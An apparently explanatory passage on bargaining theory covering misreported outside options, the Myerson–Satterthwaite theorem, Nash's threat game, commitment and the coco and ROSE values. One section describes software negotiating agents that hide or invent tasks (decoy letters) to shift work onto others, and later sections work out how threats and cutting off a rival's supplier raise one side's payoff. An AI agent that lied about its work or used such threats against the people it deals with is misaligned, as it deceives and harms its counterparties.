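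Exaggerating one's boldness is safer than reporting a false limit, because even the most extreme claim leaves both sides preferring a deal to nothing, so no deal fails. The lie only removes the disadvantage that the cautious side would have had from its caution. Barzanti and Mastroleo likewise found that, under the Nash and egalitarian solutions, a well-informed party can manipulate the result without making the deal inefficient.

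When there are several goods to divide, a side can also misstate which goods it wants more. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) analyses a game in which both sides submit utility functions and a rule such as Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's picks the division. Sobel proved that one equilibrium outcome of this game is the division a market would produce from the sides' true preferences if both had equal budgets, neither could ask for more of a good than exists, and prices adjusted until all the goods were bought. For example, if one side would spend three-quarters of its budget on fuel and the rest on spare parts, and the other side the reverse, each would get three-quarters of the good it prefers. So the division can still reflect what both sides really want when both lie, although the theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria.

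People can sometimes gain by lying even when the rules restrict what they may report. Aziz and Brown (2020), in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*, studied the division of items among several people who may say only whether they like each item. They proved that the Nash bargaining rule still rewards some false answers.

### Software agents that lie about their work

Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they began to design negotiating software. In the 1990s Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein studied agents that redistribute jobs among themselves to save effort, without paying each other. If they don't agree, each agent does its own jobs, so an agent's outside option depends on the jobs it declares.

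Their standard example has two postmen, agents 1 and 2, whose post office stands on a ring road of eight equal blocks. Agent 1 has a letter for a house one block away clockwise and another for a house three blocks away counterclockwise. Agent 2 has one letter, for the house directly opposite, four blocks away. Alone, each would walk 8 blocks. A single trip round the ring would deliver all three letters, so if both are honest they toss a coin for who makes it, and each expects to walk 4 blocks.

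Now suppose agent 1 hides the letter for the nearby house. Its remaining letter appears to need only 6 blocks of walking, three out and three back, so agent 1 can't plausibly agree to an 8-block trip. Agent 2 would have to walk 8 blocks in any case, so it loses nothing by taking both declared letters, and no other remaining deal saves any walking. Agent 1 then secretly delivers the hidden letter and walks 2 blocks instead of the expected 4. By declaring less work, it has overstated its outside option, like a seller who reports 80 instead of 60.

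The lie works because a fair coin or a fixed assignment leaves few possible deals. It fails here if the agents can use a weighted coin that sends agent 1 on the whole trip with probability *p*. On the declared figures, agent 1 saves 6 − 8*p* blocks and agent 2 saves 8*p*. The product of these savings is largest at *p* = 3/8, so agent 1 walks 8 blocks with probability 3/8 and otherwise walks 2 blocks for its secret delivery. That averages 4.25 blocks, more than the 4 it would average by being honest.

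An agent can also invent work. Suppose both postmen have letters for a near house and a far house, and each would like to take the near one. If agent 1 claims an extra letter for an address beyond the near house, the sensible division sends agent 1 in that direction, and it turns back after the near house. This phantom letter is risky because the other agent may ask to see it, so a decoy letter that the liar can produce on demand is safer. When the weighted coin decides who does the whole round, a phantom letter hurts the liar, because claiming more work means claiming a worse outside option, and Nash's solution then makes the liar more likely to do the round.

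*Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) classifies such settings by their costs. A setting is concave if adding a job never costs more when an agent already has more jobs. If agents in a concave setting use a weighted coin to give all the jobs to one of them, neither can gain by lying. The wider class of subadditive settings requires only that doing two sets of jobs together never costs more than doing them separately. In these settings, profitable decoys often exist, and an agent can use them without knowing everything about the other agent's jobs. Their earlier paper, *The case of the lying postman*, shows that the map also affects which lies work. Decoys never help if the roads form a tree, with no loops, but on other maps hiding letters can help even with a weighted coin. Designers who know the costs can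 therefore tell in advance which lies could work. Bargaining over a single price has no such structure, because the seller's limit could be almost anything.

### When talk can still carry information

Most haggling also involves non-binding messages, which economists call cheap talk. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) defines cheap talk as talk with no direct effect on payoffs. Software can separate these messages from binding offers. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), the bargaining models had one tool for making binding offers and another for sending messages.

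*Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that talk before sealed offers can change the outcome, even though a seller without an outside offer of 90 would also like to claim one. Talk carries information when a message that improves the price also puts the deal at risk, because parties with different limits then prefer different messages.

Suppose sellers can sound flexible or firm. A flexible seller sells 90% of the time at a price of 85, and a firm one sells half the time at 95. A seller with an outside option of 60 gains 22.5 on average by sounding flexible and 17.5 by sounding firm. With an outside option of 80, the seller gains 4.5 by sounding flexible and 7.5 by sounding firm. The first seller prefers to sound flexible and the second to sound firm, so the buyer can believe both. If buyers never walked away from firm sellers, both would sound firm and the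 buyer would learn nothing. Even when buyers can believe the seller, they learn only whether the seller's outside option is above or below 72.5.

Online sellers appear to use a signal of this kind. In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) analysed millions of online bargaining interactions and found that items listed at multiples of 100 dollars drew offers 8 to 12 per cent lower but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers choose round numbers to show that they will cut the price for a quicker sale. If final prices fall as much as offers do, then at the middle of both ranges, with a price 10 per cent lower and a sale 20 per cent more likely, a round number raises a seller's average gain only if the unsold item is worth less than about 40 per cent of its usual price to the seller. Sellers with better alternatives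 lose more from the lower price than they gain from the extra sales, so they have no reason to imitate the signal.

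## What no bargaining rule can do when outside options are private

The midpoint rule loses deals because each side can gain by exaggerating. A cleverer rule might use another formula, change the order of the questions, or apply only after the two sides have haggled. Economists can use a result called the revelation principle to judge all such rules at once.

A mediator can replace any procedure in which each side already behaves as well as it can given what the other does. The mediator privately asks each side for its true limit, works out how a side with that limit would have behaved in the old procedure, and carries out the result. Neither side gains by lying to the mediator, because a side that did could also have gained by behaving differently in the old procedure. So whatever strategic parties can achieve under any rules, they can also achieve under a rule where neither side gains by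 lying. Myerson (2007) notes in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, that several economists found this principle independently in the 1970s.

The midpoint rule has an honest twin of this kind. Suppose again that each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 130. The mediator closes a deal only if the buyer's limit is at least 25 above the seller's, and sets the price at

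(seller's limit + buyer's limit + 80)/3

Honest reporting is now best for both sides, but the prices and failed deals are the same as when each side shaded its reports. A rule can therefore get honest reports easily, but only by letting some deals fail.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no incentive-compatible rule can make every deal that would benefit both sides. Their proof assumes one seller and one buyer of a single item, both risk-neutral, each knowing only its own limit. The two limits are statistically independent, and each can fall anywhere in some range. The ranges overlap, so sometimes no deal is worthwhile. Either side may refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider adds money.

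A seller with a limit of 60 can always imitate one with a limit of 61, making the same deals and gaining 1 more from each. To keep the seller at 60 honest, the rule must give it an expected gain at least as large as that of the seller at 61, plus 1 times that seller's chance of a deal. The same comparison holds between 61 and 62, and so on up to 130.

If every worthwhile deal goes through, a seller with limit *t* trades with probability (130 − *t*)/100. Adding up these probabilities over limits from 60 to 130 shows that a seller with a limit of 60 must expect to gain at least 24.5 dollars. This seller meets a buyer with a higher limit 70 per cent of the time, and the surplus then averages 35 dollars, so the expected surplus is also 24.5 dollars. The rule would therefore have to give the seller the entire surplus, and by the same reasoning it would have to give the buyer the entire surplus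 too. Over all possible pairs, that would take 33.3 dollars on average, but the surplus averages only 16.7 dollars.

An outsider could subsidize the deal. For example, the seller could receive the buyer's limit while the buyer pays only the seller's limit, and the outsider pays the difference. In the sale, the seller gets 100, the buyer pays 60 and the outsider pays 40. Neither side can then improve its price by misreporting, so both are honest and every worthwhile deal goes through. This costs the outsider 16.7 dollars per encounter on average, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no scheme that achieves this costs less.

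Even fewer worthwhile deals go through if the two sides can trade only through a broker who wants a profit. In this example, the broker's most profitable rule closes a deal only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 50. The broker would turn away the seller at 60 and the buyer at 100, although they could share a surplus of 40. One encounter in eight ends in a deal, compared with one in two if every worthwhile deal went through.

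The theorem doesn't apply when limits can take only a few separate values, and a simple rule may then work. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's limit is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, with equal chances. A fixed price of 2, which either side may refuse, makes every worthwhile deal. The fixed price stops working if limits in between have even a small chance of arising. The theorem also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to each trader whether or not they own the item. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped that assumption for goods that people want more of as they get richer, and found that efficient trade is possible if private information doesn't affect the traders' preferences too strongly.

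The losses implied by the theorem need not be large. In the uniform example, the best possible rule keeps 84 per cent of the gains. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) studies a simpler rule, a single price that both sides take or leave. If the median seller's limit is below the median buyer's, such a price can secure at least half of the possible gains.

### When both sides know that a deal is better than none

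In many negotiations, such as a contract renewal between a firm and its long-standing supplier, both sides may be sure that a deal beats any alternative, while neither knows how good the other's alternative is. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here because the ranges of the seller's and buyer's possible limits don't overlap, and it is easy to close every deal. If the seller's outside option lies between 50 and 70 and the buyer's between 90 and 110, a fixed price of 80 leaves each at least 10 better off than going elsewhere, and neither has to report anything.

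The trouble is that the price doesn't depend on the outside options. Under Nash's solution, a seller with an outside option of 70 would get a higher price than one with 50. Van Damme and Lang asked whether some efficient rule could preserve that difference when only the seller knows its outside option. In their model, both sides know what every possible agreement is worth to each of them, and only the payoffs from disagreement are private.

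The simplest case is when the two outside options are independent. An efficient rule always produces a deal, so the seller never collects its outside option. Sellers with outside options of 50 and 70 both want the highest expected price, and they expect to meet the same buyers. If reporting 70 led to a higher expected price than reporting 50, both would report 70. If the rule is also honest, every report must therefore lead to the same expected price.

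Van Damme and Lang's Theorem 1 extends this to correlated outside options under two conditions. The frontier of efficient deals must be a straight line, as it is when the parties are risk-neutral and can divide money freely. The beliefs must also give every combination of the two sides' outside options some chance of occurring (full support). An efficient rule that makes honesty best then gives each side the same expected payoff whatever its outside option is.

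The earlier argument no longer suffices, because a seller with 70 may expect to face a different buyer than a seller with 50 does. Van Damme and Lang treat the reports as moves in a game over a fixed total, so any gain for the seller is a loss for the buyer. Each side then has a way of reporting that guarantees it a certain average payoff, and the two guarantees add up to the total. No seller can expect less than the seller's guarantee, since it could switch to that way of reporting. If some seller expected more, buyers would on average get less than their own guarantee, and they could switch too. So every seller expects exactly the guarantee.

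Their opening example involves no money transfers. Two people must decide which of them gets a single dollar, and they may agree on a lottery. If they can't agree, each gets 25 cents. Someone who dislikes risk finds the certain 25 cents more attractive relative to a lottery, and so has a better fallback. If one person values the 25 cents as much as a 40 per cent chance of the dollar, the other values it as much as a 25 per cent chance, and both know this, Nash's solution gives the more cautious one the dollar with probability 57.5 per cent. But if each person's attitude to risk is private, and both are sure that the other prefers a fair coin toss to the 25 cents, the only efficient rule that treats them alike is the coin toss.

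In the sale, a seller who privately improves its offer from 50 to 70 gains nothing from it under any efficient rule. The advice to improve one's BATNA, which is sound under Nash's assumptions, fails unless the other side can verify the improvement. Van Damme and Lang call the advice only incomplete, because their model takes outside options as given and doesn't cover the choice to look for a better one. Since an efficient rule can't use the outside options, the parties lose nothing by keeping them secret, and a buyer can't work out the seller's limit from a price that doesn't depend on it. The theorem doesn't determine the price. Everyone would accept any fixed price from 70 to 90, and 80 stands out only because the example is symmetric.

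The impossibility depends on full support, meaning that every combination of outside options can occur. Suppose instead that the local market is either expensive, so the seller has an offer of 70 and the buyer would pay 110 elsewhere, or cheap, so the seller has an offer of 50 and the buyer would pay 90. A rule could set the price at 85 if the reports are 70 and 110, set it at 75 if they are 50 and 90, and refuse a deal if the reports contradict each other. A seller with an offer of 50 who claims 70 then gets 50 instead of 75. The buyer also loses by lying, so both report honestly, and the seller gets a higher price when the outside offer is higher. But if there is any chance that a seller with an offer of 70 meets a buyer who would pay 90 elsewhere, the rule sometimes refuses a deal that would benefit both.

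An efficient rule can also sometimes respond to private outside options when the frontier is not straight. It cannot if either side has at most two possible outside options, but van Damme and Lang constructed an example with three on each side in which it can. In their example, the two parties can choose a compromise that each values at 0.7, or give one side everything, worth 1, and the other nothing. A party with a strong outside option nearly always faces one with a weak option. If both claim to be strong, their exact reports decide who gets everything, which is efficient but worth only about 0.5 to each on average. A weak party that bluffs risks this outcome, so the rule can give a strong party about 0.75 and a weak one about 0.58 without losing a deal. The same construction works when money is available but the parties have too little of it. With three or more parties, an efficient rule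 can respond to outside options even on a straight frontier, provided the options are correlated.

Dividing the gains equally is harder still if each side must expect the same gain over its outside option, whatever the two options are. A seller whose outside option is worth 70 must then expect exactly 20 more than a seller whose option is worth 50. But the seller with 50 can imitate the seller with 70 and get the same price whenever there is a deal, so the seller with 70 can be 20 better off only if it never makes a deal. Van Damme and Lang prove that when outside options are independent, such a rule never produces a deal, except possibly when both sides have their worst option.

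### Rules that respond to private options and lose deals

A rule can give a better deal to a party with a better outside option if the rule is allowed to end without a deal sometimes. *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (Harsanyi and Selten, 1972) extends Nash's product to private outside options. It treats each party as several possible parties, one for each outside option the party might have. It raises each possible party's expected gain to the power of that possible party's probability, multiplies the results, and picks the outcome with the highest product. Harsanyi and Selten applied this method to the equilibria of one particular bargaining game. Myerson pointed out in 1979 that the product could also be maximized over all incentive-compatible rules.

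For example, suppose the seller's outside option is worth 50 with probability 3/4 and 70 with probability 1/4, and the buyer can buy elsewhere for 110 with probability 3/4 and for 90 with probability 1/4. A side is strong if it has the better of its two possible options and weak if it has the worse. At a fixed price of 80, a strong side gains 10 and a weak side gains 30. A different rule gives the highest product. Under that rule, two weak sides trade at 80, a strong seller gets 87.5 from a weak buyer, and a strong buyer pays a weak seller 72.5. Two strong sides make no deal, although they could share a gain of 20.

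A strong side now expects to gain 13.1 and a weak one 28.1. If a weak seller claims to be strong, it gets 87.5 three-quarters of the time and nothing extra otherwise. Its average gain is still 28.1, so it has no reason to lie. The rule loses one deal in sixteen and 2.5 per cent of the average surplus.

Van Damme and Lang object that the parties will keep bargaining after the rule ends the talks. When two strong sides have reported honestly and the talks end, each knows that the other is strong and that both would gain from a deal at 80. If they then make that deal, a weak seller expects to do better by claiming to be strong, so the rule no longer gets honest reports. Solutions that lose deals on purpose therefore suit only parties who can commit to walking away. For parties who can renegotiate, van Damme and Lang conclude that theory does not yet have a good solution.

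Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, derived another solution from three axioms, one of them a version of Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. It divides the gains equally in what Myerson calls virtual utility, which overstates the difference between a party's own position and that of the weaker party who might imitate it. In his Nobel lecture, he works through an example in which an item is worth 0 or 80 to the seller and 100 or 20 to the buyer, with equal chances. A seller who values the item at 80 is strong, as is a buyer who values it at 20. A deal is worthwhile unless both are strong.

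| Rule | Chance of a deal if one side is strong | Price if the seller is the strong one | Strong side's average gain | Weak side's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the difference, both honest | 1 | 90 | 5 | 30 |
| Honest rule with the most trade | 5/6 | 80 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Myerson's solution | 1/2 | 100 | 5 | 25 |

The natural rule, splitting the difference, rewards bluffing. A weak seller who claims to be strong against an honest buyer gains 45 instead of 30. In one equilibrium of that rule, both weak sides bluff 60 per cent of the time, and the average surplus falls from 35 to 20. Among rules that give neither side a reason to lie, the one with the most trade loses only one worthwhile deal in nine, but strong parties gain nothing from it. Myerson's solution treats a seller whose fallback is 80 as though that fallback were 100. When this seller meets a weak buyer, who values the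 item at 100, there is no virtual surplus for them to share, so the price is 100 and the deal goes through only half the time. A third of worthwhile deals fail under this solution, but strong sides gain as much as they would if everyone split the difference honestly.

These rules also depend on keeping each side's report secret from the other. Under the honest rule with the most trade, a weak seller who learned that the buyer had reported a weak position could claim to be strong and expect 66.7 instead of 50.

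The solutions of Harsanyi and Selten and of Myerson can differ even when lying is impossible. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, give the example of a laptop maker and a chip supplier. When production starts, both will see whether the supplier has a new chip or an old one, and the contract can depend on which it is. The supplier dislikes risk, and Harsanyi and Selten's solution pays it 4 million dollars either way. Myerson's solution, adapted to facts that both sides will be able to verify, pays 4.5 million for the new chip and 3.5 million for the old, because the new chip tends to raise profits. De Clippel and colleagues also modelled the talks as a game in which each side proposes a contract and decides whether to insist on it. As the payoff lost by insisting shrinks, the efficient outcomes in which both sides give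 way approach Myerson's solution, under fairly mild conditions. This is some evidence that Myerson's solution describes what bargainers would do, though only where both sides eventually learn the private facts.

### Haggling with private outside options

Most negotiators have no mediator. They make offers one after another, and each side learns something from the other's refusals. A seller can start high and come down, so that buyers with poor alternatives pay the high price early and the others wait. Economists call this screening. A buyer can also signal, by holding out, that it can manage without an early deal.

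Screening tends to fail when the buyer has no outside option, because the buyer expects the price to fall and waits, which forces the seller to cut it sooner. When offers follow each other quickly, the price drops almost at once to about what the most reluctant buyer would pay, a prediction known as the Coase conjecture. Board and Pycia (2014) showed in *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture* that an outside option reverses this. In their model, the seller makes all the offers and the buyer can leave in any round. The seller charges the monopoly price and never lowers it.

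Fanning (2022), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, explains why. Suppose some buyers refuse the opening price and stay, and the lowest limit among them is 70. The seller will never ask less than 70, because everyone still there would pay that much. The buyer at 70 can then do no better than its outside option, and staying only delays that, so it should have left at once. The same applies to whoever is next lowest, so nobody refuses and stays, and the seller has no reason to cut the price. If the seller in the sale won't sell below 60 and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 130, its best price is 95. The buyer, whose limit is 100, accepts and keeps only 5 of the 40 that the trade is worth. Buyers with limits between 60 and 95, half of those worth trading with, go elsewhere.

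The result holds only if the buyer can leave at any time and can't make counter-offers. Oddly, as Fanning notes, the same logic implies that a buyer who knew its limit and could buy elsewhere before the talks would never start them. If the outside option instead turns up at random moments that the seller can see, frequent offers again bring the price down almost at once.

Haggling also gives each side a reason to seem stubborn. If there is a small chance that the buyer is obstinate and will never pay more than a fixed price, an ordinary buyer may pretend to be obstinate in the hope that the seller gives in. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, found that outside options can make this pretence pointless. If the buyer insists on 55 and the seller can get 60 elsewhere, the seller leaves. When leaving is better than giving in, each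 ordinary party shows that it is flexible as soon as it can. If the buyer insisted on 65 instead, the seller might still give in. In their model, the outside options are known, and the private fact is whether a party is obstinate.

Fanning allowed for such milder demands and made both the buyer's value for the item and its outside option private. The seller has no other use for the item. As obstinate parties become very rare, the seller can successfully charge any price up to a ceiling, and the buyer accepts or leaves with almost no delay. The ceiling is the larger of half the lowest value the buyer might place on the item and the least the buyer could gain elsewhere. If the item is certainly worth 130 to the buyer, who could gain anything from almost 0 to 130 elsewhere, the seller charges about 65 and half of the possible buyers leave. If the item might be worth only 10 to the buyer, the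 ceiling falls to about 5. Under Board and Pycia's assumptions the price could stay high, so a buyer's power to make demands can matter more than how good its outside option is.

Bargaining does not always end without delay either. Chang also found that when the seller knows neither the buyer's value nor the buyer's outside option, the two sides sometimes settle late, even under the bargaining procedure that is best for the seller.

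An outside option can even hurt the side that has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* considers a seller who can leave the talks and sell on the open market. Without that option, a buyer who values the item little can show this by answering slowly, and a buyer who values it highly accepts the seller's offer at once. With the option, the seller may leave during the delay, so slow answers become a less useful signal. Buyers who value the item highly then can't always accept immediately, and the seller ends up with less than it would without the option.

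## Moving the disagreement point on purpose

A side can also change an outside option, its own or the other side's, before or during the talks. Nash's solution puts an exact value on each change. Write S for the largest joint payoff the two sides can reach, and d₁ and d₂ for their disagreement payoffs. If they can transfer money freely, each gains half the surplus, so side 1 ends up with

d₁ + (S − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (S + d₁ − d₂)/2

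In the sale, suppose again that the item is worth 130 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, so S is 130. If the seller's disagreement payoff is 60 and the buyer's is 30, the seller gets (130 + 60 − 30)/2 = 80.

Only the difference d₁ − d₂ matters in this formula, so side 1 gains as much by lowering side 2's disagreement payoff as by raising its own. Suppose the seller persuades the shop that charges 100 to stop supplying the buyer, whose next cheapest source charges 120. The buyer's disagreement payoff falls from 30 to 10 and the price rises to 90. The price also rises to 90 if the seller instead finds a rival bidder who offers 80.

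If the talks fail, the two sides together have 110 when the seller has found the better offer, but 70 when it has removed the supplier. If the talks have a one-in-ten chance of failing, the seller averages 89 after finding the better offer and 87 after removing the supplier. Harming the buyer is therefore as profitable for the seller as honestly improving its own outside option only when a deal is certain.

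A threat can benefit the side making it even if carrying it out would hurt both sides, as long as it would hurt the other side more. The gain is half the difference between the two harms. The buyer who commits to posting a damaging review cuts the seller's fallback from 60 to 30, which lowers the price from 80 to 65. If posting the review would also cost the buyer 10, the price falls to 70 instead, and the buyer still gains 10.

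These calculations treat the outside options as the disagreement point. Under the outside option principle, which gave a price of 65, the seller would gain nothing by cutting off the shop charging 100.

### Nash's game of threats

Nash's 1953 theory made the choice of fallbacks part of the bargaining. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes his game in two stages. First, each side independently commits to the action, possibly chosen at random, that it will take if there is no deal. The payoffs from the two actions become the disagreement point, and the sides then receive the Nash bargaining solution for that point.

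In the following example, one side, called Row, chooses the row, and the other, called Column, chooses the column. Each cell lists Row's payoff first, then Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Row harms | 3, −3 | 0, −4 |

Row and Column each do better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is (5, 5), which also gives the largest joint payoff. Without commitments, the two sides would have nothing to bargain about.

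Now suppose that they can bind themselves to threats and pay each other money. S is 10, so Row gets (10 + d₁ − d₂)/2 and Column gets the rest. Row wants the difference d₁ − d₂ to be as large as possible, and Column wants it as small as possible. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

| Row's payoff minus Column's | Column threatens to cooperate | Column threatens to retaliate |
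|---|---|---|
| Row threatens to cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| Row threatens to harm | 6 | 4 |

Row threatens harm because a payoff difference of 6 or 4 in its favor is better for it than 0. Column threatens to retaliate, which reduces the difference from 6 to 4. The threat point is then (0, −4), so Row gets (10 + 4)/2 = 7 and Column gets 3. To reach this split, both cooperate and Column pays Row 2 out of its 5. Without Column's threat, the split would have been 8 to 2.

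Nash proved that his threat game always has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria give the same payoffs. But a side can do worse in it than with no bargaining, as Column does here by getting 3 instead of 5. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives another example. Row's threat also depends on Column being able to pay. If the sides can't transfer money, (5, 5) is better for both than any other cell, and Nash's solution selects it whatever they threaten.

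The threat point need not involve hostile actions. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes two hot-dog vendors who choose each day between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they split the customers equally if they go to the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, where the first earns $300 and the second $100. If the second vendor went to the airport instead, the first would earn $600 and the second $80.

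Going to the beach is also each vendor's best threat, so the disagreement point is (300, 100). An agreement adds 280, which the vendors split equally to end up with 440 and 240. The second vendor goes to the airport, and the first pays it 160. Neither has to commit to an action it would regret if the talks failed.

### Making a threat credible

In the matrix, neither side would want to carry out its threat if the talks failed. Row would get 0 by harming Column but 2 by cooperating, and Column would get −4 by retaliating but −3 by cooperating. If each expects the other not to follow through, neither has a reason to give in, and the split goes back to 5 each. The 7 to 3 split therefore depends on binding commitments.

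In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives the example of a house buyer who makes such a commitment through an enforceable bet with a third party not to pay more than a certain price. In the sale, a buyer who would forfeit 50 for paying more than 61 would rather buy elsewhere for 100 than pay the seller 62. A seller who knows this does better to accept 61 than to take the rival offer of 60. The buyer gains by giving up the freedom to pay more. But if the seller also made a bet not to accept less than 99, the two would lose the whole surplus.

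Schelling also studied threats that involve chance. Suppose Row commits to harming Column only with probability *q* if the talks fail. Column still does best to threaten retaliation, and Row's payoff at the threat point exceeds Column's by 4*q*, so Row gets 5 + 2*q*. A one-in-four chance of harm gives Row an extra 0.5 and risks less damage than a threat of certain harm if something goes wrong.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a threatener can also carry out part of a threat to show commitment. The same page reports an argument that a person might have the advantage over an AI system that could predict them perfectly but that they couldn't understand. The person could commit first because the system would know the commitment was real, but the system couldn't prove its own commitments in the same way.

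Even a binding threat can leave the two sides worse off in total. Nash's solution assumes that they always reach a deal after choosing their threats, but a fifth of the pairs who bargained freely in Anbarci and Feltovich's 2017 experiment failed to agree. If talks over the matrix fail that often, Row averages 5.6 and Column 1.6. Without threats, they would have lost nothing when talks failed, because both would have continued to cooperate for 5 each. Row still gains from the threat, but the two sides together lose 2.8 out of 10.

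Row gains 2 if the threat works and loses 5 if it has to carry it out, so on average it profits if the talks fail less than two-sevenths of the time. Row might misjudge that chance. Column may not understand the message or may be unable to pay, or a program may wrongly classify the talks as over and carry out the threat. If the commitment is binding, Row cannot correct the error.

### Threats during a long negotiation

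Some threats are things the sides already do while they negotiate, such as keeping tariffs in place until two countries sign a trade treaty. Abreu and Pearce modelled two sides who play the same game in every round and can at any time sign an enforceable contract for all future rounds. Many splits are possible in equilibrium, so this model doesn't predict a single one. They then added a small chance that either side is stubborn, meaning that it follows a fixed plan of demands and actions. As in Compte and Jehiel's model, ordinary bargainers may imitate stubborn ones.

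Suppose the two sides in the matrix can sign contracts that include payments. Row demands 7 and harms Column in every round, while Column demands 5 and retaliates. Column would get 3 by accepting Row's demand but gets −4 while it waits, so it loses 7 a round by waiting. Row would get 5 by accepting Column's demand but gets 0 while it waits, so it loses only 5 a round. Each side would get 2 more if the other gave in than if it gave in itself.

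For both to be willing to wait, each must give in at a rate that makes waiting just worthwhile for the other. In Abreu and Pearce's formula, that rate is 3.5 times the interest rate for Row and 2.5 times for Column. Because a flexible Row is expected to give in sooner, a Row that holds out comes to look stubborn more quickly than Column does. In equilibrium, both must become certain at the same moment that the other is stubborn, and Column can make this happen only by giving in at the very start with a high probability.

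If each side has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stubborn after both have made their demands, Column gives in immediately 86 per cent of the time. This rises to 98 per cent if the chance is one in a million. Abreu and Pearce proved that the expected payoffs approach the split from Nash's threat game as stubborn bargainers become very rare, even if some of them change their demands over time or react to the other side.

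The proof assumes that each side might be a stubborn bargainer who demands Nash's split and carries out Nash's threat from the start, and that the sides know each other's payoffs. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), Abreu and Pearce conclude that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in such repeated games than in Nash's original one. This result applies better to a supplier and a retailer who trade every week than to strangers haggling over a used keyboard.

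### Choosing a different fallback

A bargaining rule that rewards threats encourages agents to prepare them. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor argues that a fallback should count only if each side would be playing its best response to the other after talks fail. The proposed rule uses an equilibrium of the game as the fallback and splits any further gain equally. In the matrix, the fallback is (5, 5), which leaves no further gain to split, and Row gains nothing from its threat.

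Many games, however, have several equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. Suppose Row also has a button that would cost Column 1,000 and Row nothing. Row is indifferent to pressing it, so both choices are consistent with equilibrium, but Row gets an extra 500 if the fallback includes pressing it. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the sides may coordinate their fallback actions through a shared random signal. These are easier to compute, but there are even more of them.

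Treutlein also finds that when there are three or more parties, two can sometimes cooperate in a way that leaves a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. If the fallback is an equilibrium, there may then be no agreement that every subgroup prefers to cooperating on its own.

An equilibrium fallback also does not protect against harm already done. Once the seller has cut off the shop charging 100, the buyer has to pay 120 elsewhere, and that becomes the fallback.

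The cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, takes the opposite approach and counts threats in full. Its inventors, Adam and Ehud Kalai, write each pair of payoffs as a shared part, equal to half the sum, and a competitive part, equal to half the difference. For the matrix, this gives:

| | Shared part, the same for both | Competitive part, for Row |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| Row cooperates, Column retaliates | 2 | 0 |
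| Row harms, Column cooperates | 0 | 3 |
| Row harms, Column retaliates | −2 | 2 |

The best shared payoff is 5. If Row maximizes the competitive part and Column minimizes it, the result is 2. The value is therefore 5 + 2 = 7 for Row and 5 − 2 = 3 for Column, the same as in Nash's threat game. Kalai and Kalai show that all the main solutions with variable threats agree when players can transfer money, and that a computer can find the value efficiently.

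They also prove that it is the only solution that meets five conditions. The joint payoff must be as large as possible. A player who does better than the other in every cell of the payoff table must get more. Adding a constant to one player's payoffs must add the same constant to that player's value. Adding an action that only duplicates a mixture of existing ones must change nothing, and an extra action must never make the player who has it worse off. The last condition encourages players to reveal all their options to an arbiter.

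Diffractor rejects that condition. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one car has no steering wheel, the other driver should swerve. Adding a steering wheel to that car can hurt its driver, because the other driver can now demand that they swerve some of the time. It may be sensible to give way to someone who cannot avoid harming you, but not to pay someone who chooses to threaten you. Under the coco value, Row's harmful button earns Row 500, and a more harmful button would earn Row more.

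But the same value also rewards useful actions. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai describe a player who can give up 1 so that another gains 3. Under the coco value, the second player pays the first 2, and each ends up with 1. They also extend the value to some private information, if both sides can check the facts after the game, as they can with a weather forecast but not with how much someone enjoys owning a work of art. The seller's rival offer would qualify only if the buyer could later see it. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give a simple formula for a value of this kind with any number of players.

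Diffractor later proposed a third rule, the ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction"), on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. One side moves first and assumes that the other will choose its own best response. The first side may pay the other just enough to choose a response that is better for them jointly. The second side then suggests the best joint outcome of the whole game, guarantees the first side what it could already get, and keeps the rest. The ROSE value is the average of the results from the two possible orders.

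In the matrix, if Row moves first and cooperates, Column's best response is also to cooperate, and each gets 5. If Row moves first and harms, it gets at most 3. Column can get at most 5 by moving first, so the ROSE value is (5, 5).

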